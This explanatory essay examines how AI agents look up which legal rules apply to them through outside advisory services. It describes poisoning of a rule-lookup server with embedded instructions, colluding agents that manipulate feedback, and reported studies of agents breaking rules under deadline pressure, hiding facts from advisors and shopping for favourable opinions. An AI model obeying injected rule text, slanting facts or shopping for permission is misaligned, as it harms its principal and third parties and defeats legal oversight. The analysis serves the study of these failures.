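# Trusting an outside service to tell an agent which rules apply to it

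## What an agent does when it looks up its rules, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with a software tool and checking the result. Companies already use agents to answer customers, write code and order stock. Statutes, court decisions, contracts and website terms set rules for much of this work. No agent stores all of these rules, so in several designs it asks an outside service which ones apply before it acts. The service may give a wrong answer, and some of the people involved with it may want it to.

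Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent reorders goods every night. A lower court has just found one of the retailer's regular suppliers liable for unpaid tax, and the supplier has appealed. The agent has to decide whether it may place tonight's order with that supplier. The retailer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and will be responsible if the order breaks a rule.

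Even finding the right rule takes some work. Public buyers in the EU have a rule for almost exactly this case. Under Article 57 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), a public body must exclude a bidder from a tender if it knows that the bidder has not paid its taxes and a decision with "final and binding effect" has established the breach. If the body can prove the breach only in some other way, it may exclude the bidder, and its national government may require it to. Neither provision applies once the bidder has paid or entered a binding arrangement to pay. The directive does not bind a private retailer, but a careful one might copy the test into its own purchasing policy. The result would then depend largely on whether a judgment under appeal is final and binding. The directive leaves that question to the law of the supplier's country or the buyer's, and the two laws may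 differ.

The retailer's own VAT deductions could also be at risk. In the UK, a business can lose the right to deduct the VAT on a purchase connected with VAT fraud if it should have known that such a connection was the only reasonable explanation for the purchase. HMRC, the UK tax authority, once argued that it was enough if the business should have known that a connection was more likely than not. The Court of Appeal rejected that in 2010, in a judgment that *The Kittel principle intervention*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, quotes at length. Owing tax is not the same as fraud, so the lower court's finding would hardly meet the test on its own. But the finding is a fairly obvious warning sign, and HMRC looks at how a buyer responded to such signs.

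### Why an agent would ask at all

A human buyer would ask the legal department which rules apply, but an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers in a dozen countries faces such questions all day, and yesterday's answer may not hold today. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a vaccination programme. A patient registered with a clinic in one state wants the injection in another. Each state has its own health policy, eligibility can change whenever a new variant of the virus appears, and checking one patient may mean combining several policies that contradict each other.

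Several layers of law can apply within a single country too. For an organisation in Quebec, *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) lists federal statutes, provincial statutes, municipal by-laws and the treaties that frame them. Which ones matter depends on the field the agent works in, the kind of outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), so the agent's design is little help in identifying them. For example, different duties apply to the same software if somebody moves it from buying toner to screening job applicants.

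Private companies also set rules. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access in their terms of service. They add that platforms often block or slow down agents in secret. An agent can't look up the rules behind this if the platforms haven't published them.

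Businesses had this problem before they had agents, and some governments have built tools for it. Polish firms used to search the court register, the business register and the VAT register separately to check on a trading partner. According to the Polish government's *Integrated Business Data* page, this wasted time and increased the risk of errors, and a single search tool now brings the company and VAT records together. An agent would benefit in the same way, but a fault in the shared tool would affect everyone who uses it.

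### From the rule source to the act

The path from a rule to an act runs like this:

rule source → lookup service → agent → act

A rule source is the body or text that makes or records a rule, which here means the legislature, the court and the retailer's purchasing policy. A lookup service is an outside service that tells the agent which rules apply to it or whether an act is allowed. An advisory is one answer from such a service, such as "permitted", "forbidden" or "unclear". Making a rule, reporting it and applying it to the facts are separate jobs, done by people or machines. A service that reports rules very well can still be very bad at applying them.

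The first stage is making the rule. An industry can lobby the legislature, a party to a case can appeal, and a site owner can rewrite its terms overnight. Most of this is legal, and a foolish rule is still the rule if a legislature validly made it. An agent that looks up such a rule and follows it has not made a lookup error.

An outside service can report outdated rules even when no one acts in bad faith. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal architecture for agents, reviews the official interfaces from which software can fetch legislation. Australia's returns a federal statute as it stood on any given date. But an amendment appears there only when the register publishes the amended version, which can happen after the amendment has taken effect. In the meantime, an agent that did everything right reads old law from an official site. Most registers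 also send out no machine-readable notice of changes. A starker case is the UK's legislation website, which carries a copy of the procurement directive to help readers of British statutes but applies no amendments made after 31 December 2020. A notice at the top of the page explains this, but a program that extracts only Article 57 will not see it.

If the appeal court reverses the finding against the supplier, a service that stored the original judgment can mislead even when it quotes that judgment word for word. Some amendments to legislation also apply retroactively. Blycha and colleagues therefore want every record to show both the date on which the provision applied to the act and the version in force when someone checked.

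Outsiders can also tamper with the lookup. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical attack on a popular server that volunteers maintain and that agents use to look up regulatory text, among other things. An attacker contributes an update that looks routine. The tool still returns the text agents expect, but with extra instructions embedded in it, and within hours agents at dozens of unconnected organisations are following them. The server's operator does not know who its users are, so it may not be able to warn them. Although the scenario is hypothetical, the report cites experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions worked well against agents on live servers.

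Next, somebody has to apply the rule to the facts, which mostly come from the asker, such as whether the supplier has paid since the judgment, or whether the order goes to the company that lost in court or to a sister company with a similar name. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested what happens when such facts are missing by giving five models ordinary office tasks in which the deciding fact was never visible. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the folder contains a pay-planning document that only HR and management may see, though its title doesn't indicate this. Each model broke company policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks, even though there was no attacker and nobody meant harm. The tasks were designed to hide the deciding fact, so the high rate is expected and isn't evidence that the models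 were careless. The result does show that even a perfect copy of the policy would have helped them little. When Wu and Gong gave the missing facts to a separate checking program, it was correct in 93% of cases, compared with 69% for a filter that used only the visible content.

An agent that has been told which rule applies may still break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. State regulation required an environmental certificate from suppliers on purchases over $1,000, and the certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Telling Gemini 3 Flash that audits were unlikely and the fine was small cut its compliance from 100% to 34%. When the prompt worded the rule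 as plain information, with the same small fine and an employee pleading a deadline, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked helped, but only one model recovered fully when there was a deadline.

Those figures come from about 25 runs per condition, and ten of the twelve models were open-weight, of the sort a firm might adapt for itself. The exact percentages will not carry over to today's strongest systems, but the drops are too large to be noise. A manager in a hurry can cancel the effect of a correct advisory without touching the lookup service.

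### Six failures

Six things can go wrong with the advice or with how the agent gets it. Each could happen in the purchasing agent's case.

- Honest error is a wrong answer that nobody intended. The service still lists the supplier as liable a week after the appeal court cleared it.
- Poisoning means altering or planting rule text so that agents who read it act on false rules. Someone puts up a page dressed as a tax-office notice, according to which buyers may ignore judgments under appeal.
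- Capture means that an interested party gains lasting influence over what a genuine rule source or lookup service says. A suppliers' association wins control of the committee that writes the service's criteria, and "forbidden" quietly becomes very rare.
- A conflict of interest exists when the advisor gains from one answer rather than another. The service earns a commission on every order that goes ahead.
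- Opinion shopping means asking several advisors, or one advisor repeatedly, and using only the favourable answer. The agent asks five services, gets four refusals and files the fifth reply.
- Slanted facts can spoil the answer of an honest advisor. The agent asks about "a supplier with a billing query at the tax office" and leaves out the judgment.

The asker causes opinion shopping and slanted facts, so a better lookup service will not fix them. Distinguishing the failures matters because a remedy for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse. A digital signature on the rule text lets an agent detect tampering after publication, but a captured service can validly sign its own slanted criteria. A second opinion is a sensible guard against honest error, but it also gives an opinion shopper another answer to choose from.

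Asking twice does little harm if the agent considers both answers, but it becomes a problem when someone keeps asking until the answer is yes and then stops. When Okamoto and colleagues had a user reply "can you double-check that?", assistants that had first broken the rule often corrected themselves, and those that had followed it kept their choice 80 to 100% of the time. The least compliant model showed the opposite pattern.

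### Accurate sources and authoritative ones

An accurate source reports the rule correctly, while an authoritative source is one whose classification the group or the legal system acts on, whether or not that classification is wise. People confuse the two because the best sources are both, but in ordinary administration a source can be one without being the other.

Singapore's statutes website displays the country's legislation, including past versions, but Blycha and colleagues note that the authoritative text is the one in the Government Gazette. If the two differ by even a word, the Gazette's version prevails.

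American sales tax offers the reverse case, in which sellers can safely follow an official source that is wrong. States that belong to a joint sales-tax agreement each publish a table of what they tax. Under the terms in Streamlined Sales Tax's *Taxability Matrix*, a seller who charged the wrong amount because of an error in the state's table does not owe the state the difference. The Washington State Legislature has written this protection into statute and extended it to sellers who relied on the previous version of the table, for at least thirty days after the state gives notice of a change. A private adviser who spotted an error would be more accurate than the state's table, but the statute covers reliance on the state's information, so a seller who relied on a mistaken private table could not claim the relief.

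Poland's list of registered VAT payers has similar force, and businesses paying suppliers there face a problem close to the purchasing agent's. *What is the whitelist of VAT payers*, by the accounting firm Rödl, explains that a business faces sanctions if it pays a supplier through a bank account missing from the list, unless it notifies the tax office within seven days. The buyer has to file this notice even if the supplier is honest and the omission is a clerical error.

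So the agent needs to find out how often a service is right and whether anyone with authority will honour its answer. A good track record settles only the first question. A legal database that is very good at predicting how the appeal court will rule is useful to the retailer, but it gives no protection if the prediction is wrong.

### How far one advisory should move the agent

How often a service is right can at least be put into numbers. Before asking, the agent has some probability that the order is allowed. An advisory should change it, and the tidiest way to work out by how much is to use odds, that is, the probability that the order is allowed divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

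odds after the advisory = odds before × (chance of hearing "permitted" if the order is allowed ÷ chance of hearing "permitted" if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the advisor answers "permitted" to 90% of allowed orders and 10% of forbidden ones. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the odds that an order is allowed start out even, one "permitted" answer raises them to 9 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

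The result depends on the agent's starting probability. If the judgment against the supplier had already lowered that probability to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, the same advisory would raise the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69.

How the advisor behaves when the true answer is no matters even more. Suppose the service with the commission still approves 90% of allowed orders but also approves half of the forbidden ones. Its ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so its "permitted" raises the agent's probability that the order is allowed from 0.5 to only about 0.64. A service that approves everything has a ratio of 1, so its answer doesn't change that probability at all. Yet if 90% of orders are allowed, that service can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. An agent, or the person setting one up, should therefore ask for the error rate on forbidden acts separately.

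## Three designs in which an agent asks an outside advisor

Someone has to choose an advisor and give it the facts before anyone can measure its error rate. The three designs described here differ greatly in who does each of these things. A legal researcher sketched one in a blog post, computer scientists built another as working software, and the third grew out of a theory about how groups keep order without police.

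### The Counselor

O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, describes an AI system that obeys a defined set of human rules even when its principal would prefer otherwise or when breaking a rule would be useful. The system would not need to store every rule, as long as it could notice when it is unsure whether an act is legal and then ask a legal expert system, which O'Keefe calls the Counselor. The Counselor could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expects one that is at least partly automated to be more efficient in the long run.

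Faced with an act that would benefit its principal, the agent works through these steps:

1. If the act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
2. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives the Counselor all the relevant information without slanting it. It gets an opinion on the expected legal consequences, weighs them against the benefit to the principal, and decides.
3. In all other cases the agent goes ahead without asking.

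The Counselor's opinion covers how likely legal trouble is and how bad it would be, not just whether an action is permitted or forbidden. It assumes an ideal dispute in which everyone knows the relevant facts and neither side has better lawyers. O'Keefe idealises the dispute because a clever agent could reduce its real legal exposure by hiding evidence or corrupting the trial, and the agent is supposed to obey the law even when nobody is likely to enforce it.

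The design is least specific about how the agent should weigh legal risk against profit. Suppose tonight's order would earn the retailer £10,000, and the Counselor estimates a 20% chance that the order is unlawful, at a cost of £30,000 if it is. The expected legal cost is 0.2 × £30,000 = £6,000, so an agent that counts legal costs and profit equally places the order. O'Keefe would have the agent weight legal risk heavily. If every pound of legal cost counts three times, the figure rises to £18,000 and the agent refuses. O'Keefe points out that an agent that avoided all legal risk would be useless, so somebody has to pick the weight, which determines how much profit justifies a given risk of breaking the law. One reader of the post replied that an agent should treat illegal acts as a chess program treats illegal moves, which it never considers. The first step already does this for clear cases.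 In doubtful cases, somebody would still have to choose how likely illegality must be before the agent refuses.

All the facts come from the agent. O'Keefe concedes in a footnote that an agent that wants a favourable opinion may hide what it knows or intends, and that getting an AI system to report its knowledge honestly is an unsolved research problem. So the design instructs the agent to inform the Counselor without bias but has no method for ensuring that it does. The last step has a similar weakness, because an agent that overlooked the tax judgment would treat the order as plainly legal and never ask. If the agent is also worse off for asking, training may teach it not to notice its doubts, which O'Keefe lists among the open problems.

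The post doesn't specify who appoints the Counselor. The retailer might buy the service from a compliance company, as firms already can, which would give the company a reason to offer opinions the retailer likes. The agent may also overrule the opinion, since it is only one of the things the agent weighs. The steps don't prevent the agent from consulting a second Counselor if it dislikes the first one's answer. O'Keefe even allows the consultation to run inside the agent, which would remove the risk of someone bribing an outside advisor but also remove the independent check.

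### What it costs to ask a lawyer

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues turned the sketch into a policy proposal that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders. They want agents to consult human lawyers in some situations. But they write that requiring an agent to do so for every legal question would "dramatically decrease its efficiency", and that a large, unavoidable loss of efficiency would make the proposal much less attractive.

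If the purchasing agent places 500 orders a night, has doubts about one in twenty, and needs 20 minutes of a lawyer's time for each doubtful order, it will take up more than eight hours of legal work a night. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely on automated advice, either from the agent itself or from specialist "AI lawyers" that work as fast as the agent.

Older test results give some support to asking an outside advisor. On LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal tasks that the article cites, language models recalled the correct rule only 59.2% of the time, while GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly in 82.2% of cases. Current models do much better, so these scores are outdated. But recall was the weaker skill, and a lookup service can supply the rules a model fails to recall.

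Participants at an August 2025 workshop in Cambridge on the article's ideas raised doubts about automated advisors, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Judges often leave parts of their real reasoning out of their opinions, and briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, so an advisor that learns from these texts learns from flawed material. Its builders must also decide whether it reads statutes by their wording or by their purpose and how it settles trade-offs between consumers and corporations, and an interested party could influence those choices without falsifying any statute.

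The advisor also needs a way to answer when the law is unclear. An agent that trusts its own reading might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The agent may not base its prediction on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or winning a pardon. When American federal courts have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law, they likewise may not take into account that the swing judge accepts bribes. This approach does not work for the many rules on government conduct that are unlikely ever to reach a court.

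### Normative advisors

The Counselor gives an opinion when the agent asks for one. In an architecture from 2022, the advisor instead keeps a running record of the agent's duties and tells the agent when they change. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) reviews this architecture and ten other systems that use the same rule language, eFLINT. In eFLINT, programmers can write a statute, a contract or a company policy as a program that computes who must do what. They write the agents in a separate language, AgentScript, as beliefs, goals and plans.

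A normative advisor is a small agent that has an eFLINT program in place of ordinary beliefs. It stores one set of rules and the facts that matter under them: who owes what to whom, which acts the rules currently allow and which duties somebody has violated. In the designers' example of a simple market, a seller offers an item and the buyer reports the offer to its advisor. The buyer decides for itself whether it needs the item, whether the price is fair and whether it has the money. If so, it accepts, and after the seller replies, it reports the acceptance to the advisor. The advisor then derives a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the seller to deliver, and sends both to the buyer. After the buyer pays and reports the payment, the advisor removes the duty to pay from its record.

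The buyer can also ask whether an act is permitted before trying it. It can have the advisor work out the effects of a hypothetical act and then undo them.

The record is only as accurate as the agent's reports. The agent has to decide what each event counts as, for example whether money arriving from a bank is the payment for this item. Van Binsbergen and colleagues stress that both this step and the reading of the law are subjective, and that people may end up disputing either in court. The program gives an unambiguous result only after somebody has settled how to classify the events and read the law. If the purchasing agent reports a judgment as a "billing query", the advisor will derive the wrong duties even if it applies the rules correctly.

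While it runs, the agent can take on a new advisor, drop an old one, ignore messages, break a duty the advisor has reported, and change its habits in any of these. The designers count this freedom as a strength because they want to model agents that break rules as well as agents that keep them.

One of their suggestions shows the danger, though. They imagine an agent that scores each advisor's "utility" and uses the score to decide which rules to keep. If utility means success at the agent's own task, advisors that rarely object will score best, and the agent will gradually start opinion shopping, though no one planned it.

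The architecture's protection against this lies outside the agent. A designer can add a market authority with its own advisor, which warns a buyer who refuses to pay and bans one who persists. A designer can also have a single advisor monitor every agent, so no agent can swap it for a more lenient one. An error in the shared rules would then affect every agent.

The design also does not help much when advisors disagree. eFLINT has no explicit way to rank conflicting rules. Its built-in behaviour puts prohibitions ahead of permissions, and powers ahead of prohibitions. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position by an act. If a buyer accepts an offer it was forbidden to accept, the program records a violation, and the buyer still has a duty to pay. This ordering is reasonable for contracts, but it does not help a purchasing agent whose tax advisor answers "forbidden" while its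 contract advisor answers "permitted". The agent also cannot compare the advisors' reasons, because neither version of the eFLINT software can report how it derived a fact.

A Dutch data-sharing scheme called DMI uses the language to check transactions against the scheme's own rules and parts of EU privacy law. The rules came to 1,543 lines of code in April 2026, and sample cases took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds, which would be quick enough for a nightly order. Advisors can also accept new rules while they run, which is convenient when the law changes but lets anyone who gains access to the update channel rewrite the rules.

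### Why a group needs one classification

In the market example, a buyer may privately believe that delivery should come before payment, and it can act on this belief without breaking any rule that the seller recognises. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, study situations in which private rules are not enough. Their paper *What is Law?* (2011) models legal order in a group that has no police and relies entirely on its members to punish one another. Punishment here includes mild responses, such as criticism or a refusal to trade. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) develops the account further.

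Punishing someone is a burden on the punisher, and it achieves little if nobody else joins in. Members of a group therefore need to know which acts the others will punish. Hadfield and Weingast use the term "classification institution" for any source of this information. It can be a court or a legislature, and in a small band of hunter-gatherers it can be just talk around the fire. The group needs a single shared classification. The institution that provides it also has to be stable, clear, general and neutral, or people will stop using it to decide what to punish.

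The classification has to be shared. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier saves £60,000 a year by evading tax and would lose £100,000 if all its customers left. If every customer follows an institution that tells them to avoid tax evaders, evasion doesn't pay. If half the customers instead follow a rival institution that tolerates evaders, the supplier loses only £50,000 and keeps evading. The customers who left have then borne the cost of finding a new supplier without stopping the evasion.

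### Model Specification Institutions

Hadfield and two co-authors have since applied the theory to AI agents. They propose bodies called Model Specification Institutions, whose members would sit in citizens' assemblies, expert panels, digital juries or oversight boards. AI developers would not choose these members. Democratic decisions would set the selection procedures, much as the law governs how judges and juries are selected.

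Each institution would publish its standards, along with examples and reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's behaviour during training. It would also provide or support a service that classifies acts on request for agents already in use. When the standards and examples leave a case unclear, the service could ask a human jury on the spot or predict the jury's verdict. Real juries would regularly hear actual cases to keep the predictions accurate. Live juries are at least as slow and expensive as lawyers, so most answers would presumably be predictions. These are likely to be least accurate in new kinds of case, where there are few verdicts to learn from.

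The proposal tests the idea on a large retailer's purchasing agent, which has orders to choose suppliers by price, quality and reputation. The supplier with unpaid taxes comes from this set of scenarios:

- A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier that allegedly opposed the official's re-election, engaged in unfair labour practices or insulted a wealthy resident.
- A long-standing supplier stands accused of tax evasion on social media, or a lower court has found it guilty, or it has merely expressed political support for not paying.
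- A supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer over old invoices and wants payment before it delivers again.
- A supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group or a political party.
- A supplier that failed to deliver on time offers a lower price, a false report to a regulator about a competitor, or money for the agent's own crypto wallet.

A retailers' association could set up an institution whose document commits members' agents to resisting political pressure. That would probably settle the case of the supplier who opposed the official. General wording would help less with the labour practices, because the agent would need to know whether a court has established them and whether the labour rules are in dispute. The insult might be a breach of civility, or the complaint might be a demand for special treatment of the rich. To decide between these, the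 agent would need worked examples or a jury.

For the unpaid taxes, a state-run institution could answer the narrower question of whether a valid court order exists. The agent would then have at least one fewer fact to establish itself, which is an improvement on both the Counselor and the normative advisors. It would still have to identify the right company and find out whether that company has paid since.

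Whether the agent follows the answer depends on what its builders aimed for, and the proposal defines two targets. One is normative competence, which compares the agent with one that knows the community's norms from the start. An agent is "ε normatively competent" if its expected results, penalties included, are worse by no more than a small amount ε. When an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε cannot be very small. A query service would reduce that loss, provided the agent can tell which institution its group really follows. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether agents can do this.

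Normative compliance is a stricter measure that counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those that would occur if it followed the group's settled pattern, whether or not anyone punishes them. Unlike a merely competent agent, a compliant one would follow an advisory even if nobody was going to enforce it. The proposal allows some deliberate deviation by an agent that is contesting a norm, but agents should be able to tell their principals the likely downsides.

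### Voluntary members and capture

Joining the retailers' institution would be voluntary. One retailer might join for the commercial benefit of being a recognised member or to save the expense of supervising its agents, while another might stay out. This fits poorly with a theory in which a group needs one classification.

The theory's partial answer is that people belong to many groups at once, and some institutions exist to decide which group governs what. The US constitution, for example, lets a religious community shun members who dress immodestly, but not physically abuse children. Similarly, the state could impose one classification on matters the public refuses to leave to individual choice, and associations could cover the rest.

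That would work for the unpaid taxes, since a state can require every buyer's agent to check for court orders. I expect more trouble with the salesperson's emails. One association might treat a supplier's politics as irrelevant to trade, while a rival might tell members to drop any supplier whose staff are abusive. If the law permits both policies, the supplier faces both, and the boycott is only partial, as in the tax example. The associations would still make their members' agents more predictable, which has some value, but their standards would be closer to club rules than to a shared normative order.

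Voluntary membership also lets the principal go opinion shopping. If a retailer has to commit to one institution in advance, its agent can't pick the most lenient answer for each order, but the retailer can still pick the most lenient institution. An association that needs members has a reason to be lenient.

The proposal does not treat capture as a separate problem. Its closest safeguard is to stop AI developers from choosing the members. According to the underlying theory, an institution must also stay neutral and open for people to keep enforcing its classifications. But people have to notice bias before they can withdraw their support, and an agent that queries the service automatically may keep obeying it long afterwards.

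Parties other than developers also have interests. If an association of retailers runs the institution, it will have a stake in the case of the supplier who wants the old invoices paid, because the debtor is a retailer. Suppliers would have no say in the institution's standard unless the selection rules gave them seats.

A single shared classification also gives people more reason to try to capture it. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same concern about courts. If one district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute, pressure on that judge would grow, and even an honest judge's odd views would spread to all the agents at once. They suggest that a randomly selected panel of district judges from around the country should hear such disputes first. Random selection makes it hard to know in advance whom to lobby. Model Specification Institutions could use random selection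 for their juries, but it would protect a standing board much less once its members were known.

### Legal knowledge bases and the choice of jurisdiction

An agent that works across borders also has to know which jurisdiction's rules to look up. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest regularly updated legal knowledge bases for each jurisdiction, which an AI system could query while working on a task. The system's standing instructions and the software around it would contain rules for choosing the jurisdiction.

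A knowledge base of this kind supplies legal material, and the agent applies it to the facts itself, so the database operator has fewer chances to please a customer with a convenient opinion. But any outdated or poisoned text directly enters the agent's reasoning, and there is no advisor's verdict to check an agent that interprets the rule to suit itself.

Choosing the jurisdiction is difficult. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. If a retailer in Ireland buys from a Polish supplier through software running in Virginia, at least three bodies of law could apply. The agent could rely on location data or on a contract clause that names the governing law, but its decision may also affect people who never signed the contract.

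Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide. If users decide, the retailer can go forum shopping and name the country with the most lenient rules on judgments under appeal. A developer would be deciding for all its customers at once. Blycha and colleagues oppose giving developers that kind of position, arguing that companies that build agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs those agents, because of conflicts of interest and the need for oversight. Legislators and courts have a better claim to decide, but two countries may each assert authority over the same order.

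## An experiment with rival chieftains: can an agent learn which source is authoritative?

When two authorities both claim to govern an act, an agent can check which one other people obey. People new to a group do this all the time, usually without being able to explain how. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a language model can do it too. Two studies from late 2026 make the task harder. Gillian Hadfield co-authored all three, so the evidence comes largely from one school of thought.

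### The village of Skymeadow

In the orchard of a simulated village called Skymeadow, agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. They are told that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, though the simulation doesn't model this benefit. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. A newcomer running on GPT-4 is prompted to "be a good citizen". Its neighbours are scripted to harvest one kind of fruit and criticise anyone who does otherwise.

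Some newcomers have an extra component called the "normative module". For each act the newcomer is considering, the module queries the language model on whether the neighbours would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. Over time, the module learns which chieftain's announcements match the neighbours' criticism, and it steers the newcomer away from acts likely to be criticised.

In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the neighbours picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one neighbour, the newcomer with the module still picked apples fairly often, and more often when it had more kinds of fruit to choose from. Sarkar and colleagues consider this reasonable because one critic barely counts as a community. With five neighbours, the newcomer picked almost no apples. A newcomer without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even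 when all its neighbours picked another fruit and criticised it.

The other experiment had several chieftains, and all the neighbours followed the same one, who again called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every version. A newcomer without the module often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few neighbours to object.

These are small experiments. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version three times and measured behaviour once it had settled, after four to eight time steps. The scripted neighbours are a bigger limitation, because they have no reason to defect, take bribes or change chieftain. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't examine what makes villagers willing to criticise each other.

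A transcript in the paper shows why watching criticism can work better than listening to the reasons people give for it. In it, four villagers who are all picking bananas urge each other to respect the elders' wisdom about diversifying the harvest, advice that would lead a newcomer who took it literally to pick plums instead.

### How the newcomer weighs its advisors

The module keeps score with the Weighted Majority Algorithm. Littlestone and Warmuth (1991), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, designed it for a learner who has a pool of advisors and doesn't know which of them is any good. In the version that Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives, it works like this:

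1. Give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and follow the heavier side.
3. When the correct answer arrives, halve the weight of every advisor that got it wrong.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks services A, B and C about five orders and later learns whether each order was allowed. The answers here are invented.

| Order | Weights of A, B, C | Answering "permitted" | Answering "forbidden" | Agent follows | Correct answer |
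|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A and B (2) | C (1) | permitted | forbidden |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | A (0.5) | B and C (1.5) | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | A and B (0.75) | C (1) | forbidden | forbidden |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.25, 1 | A and B (0.375) | C (1) | forbidden | permitted |
| 5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | A and B (0.375) | C (0.5) | forbidden | forbidden |

By the third order, C outweighs A and B together. C is then wrong about the fourth order, which makes the agent wrong too, but C keeps enough weight to decide the fifth. The agent makes two mistakes. Following C alone would have led to one, and a simple majority vote to three.

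The algorithm comes with a guarantee. If there are n advisors and the best of them makes m mistakes, the number of mistakes the agent makes, M, satisfies

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

Charikar's proof is short. The weights add up to n at the start. Whenever the agent errs, advisors with at least half the total weight gave the wrong answer, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. The best advisor's weight has been halved m times, so it is (1/2)^m. One advisor's weight can't exceed the total, so (1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound, where 2.41 is 1 ÷ log₂(4/3), rounded.

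For the five orders in the table, the bound is 6 mistakes, which is more than the agent could make. The bound becomes useful over longer runs. If the best of three services makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 orders, the agent makes at most 27. With a hundred services, the limit rises only to 40, so adding many useless services does little harm.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, but it is only relative, so if all the services are bad, the agent will be bad too. Blum notes in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* that without assumptions about the advisors' quality or independence, we can't hope for any absolute level of accuracy.

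Blum (2025) points out in *Online learning*, a set of lecture slides, that the bound is also weak when even the best advisor is mediocre. If the best of three advisors errs on 200 of 1,000 orders, the bound allows 485 mistakes, about as many as tossing a coin would produce. A randomised version picks one advisor for each order, with probability proportional to its weight, and cuts a mistaken advisor's weight by a quarter instead of a half. Its expected number of mistakes is at most about 235. However, a retailer might not want to tell a tax inspector that its agent chooses advisors at random.

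### What the neighbours cannot teach

This kind of learning depends on someone supplying the correct answer after each decision. In Skymeadow that answer comes from the neighbours' criticism, so the newcomer learns what its neighbours punish rather than what the law requires. That is the right goal if rules are whatever a group enforces, as in Hadfield and Weingast's theory of classification institutions, but it can get a purchasing agent into trouble. Suppose most buyers keep trading with the supplier that lost its tax case, and nobody objects. A service that answers "permitted" will build up a good record, while one that reports the judgment will look like the chieftain everybody ignores. A tax inspector may object three years later, but the algorithm will count that as only one mistake.

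An agent that refuses an order will also usually never find out whether the order would have been allowed, so the fourth row of the table is optimistic. Blum mentions a variant for learners who see only the result of the option they chose, but its guarantee is worse. The part of the bound that depends on the number of advisors grows in proportion to that number instead of its logarithm, so a hundred useless advisors would noticeably weaken the guarantee.

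Neighbours can also collude. Five scripted villagers were enough to turn the newcomer against the only chieftain in the village, and it costs very little to run five more agents. A group of suppliers could have their agents complain whenever a buyer follows a strict service. Nothing in the module distinguishes a community from one person with several accounts. The retailer could give trusted sources a higher starting weight, which Littlestone and Warmuth allow. If an official court register started at 1,024 and an unknown service at 1, the register would have to make ten more mistakes than its rival before their weights were equal. But if the colluders also control the feedback, they can erase that difference with ten rounds of false complaints.

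A good service can turn bad too, for example after an interested party captures it. Suppose one of two services is right 20 times in a row while the other is wrong, and then they swap places. The agent will follow the service that is now wrong through 20 more mistakes before the weights are equal. Littlestone and Warmuth offer a variant that stops weights from falling below a threshold, so that a discredited service can recover faster, and the agent doesn't need to know when the change happened.

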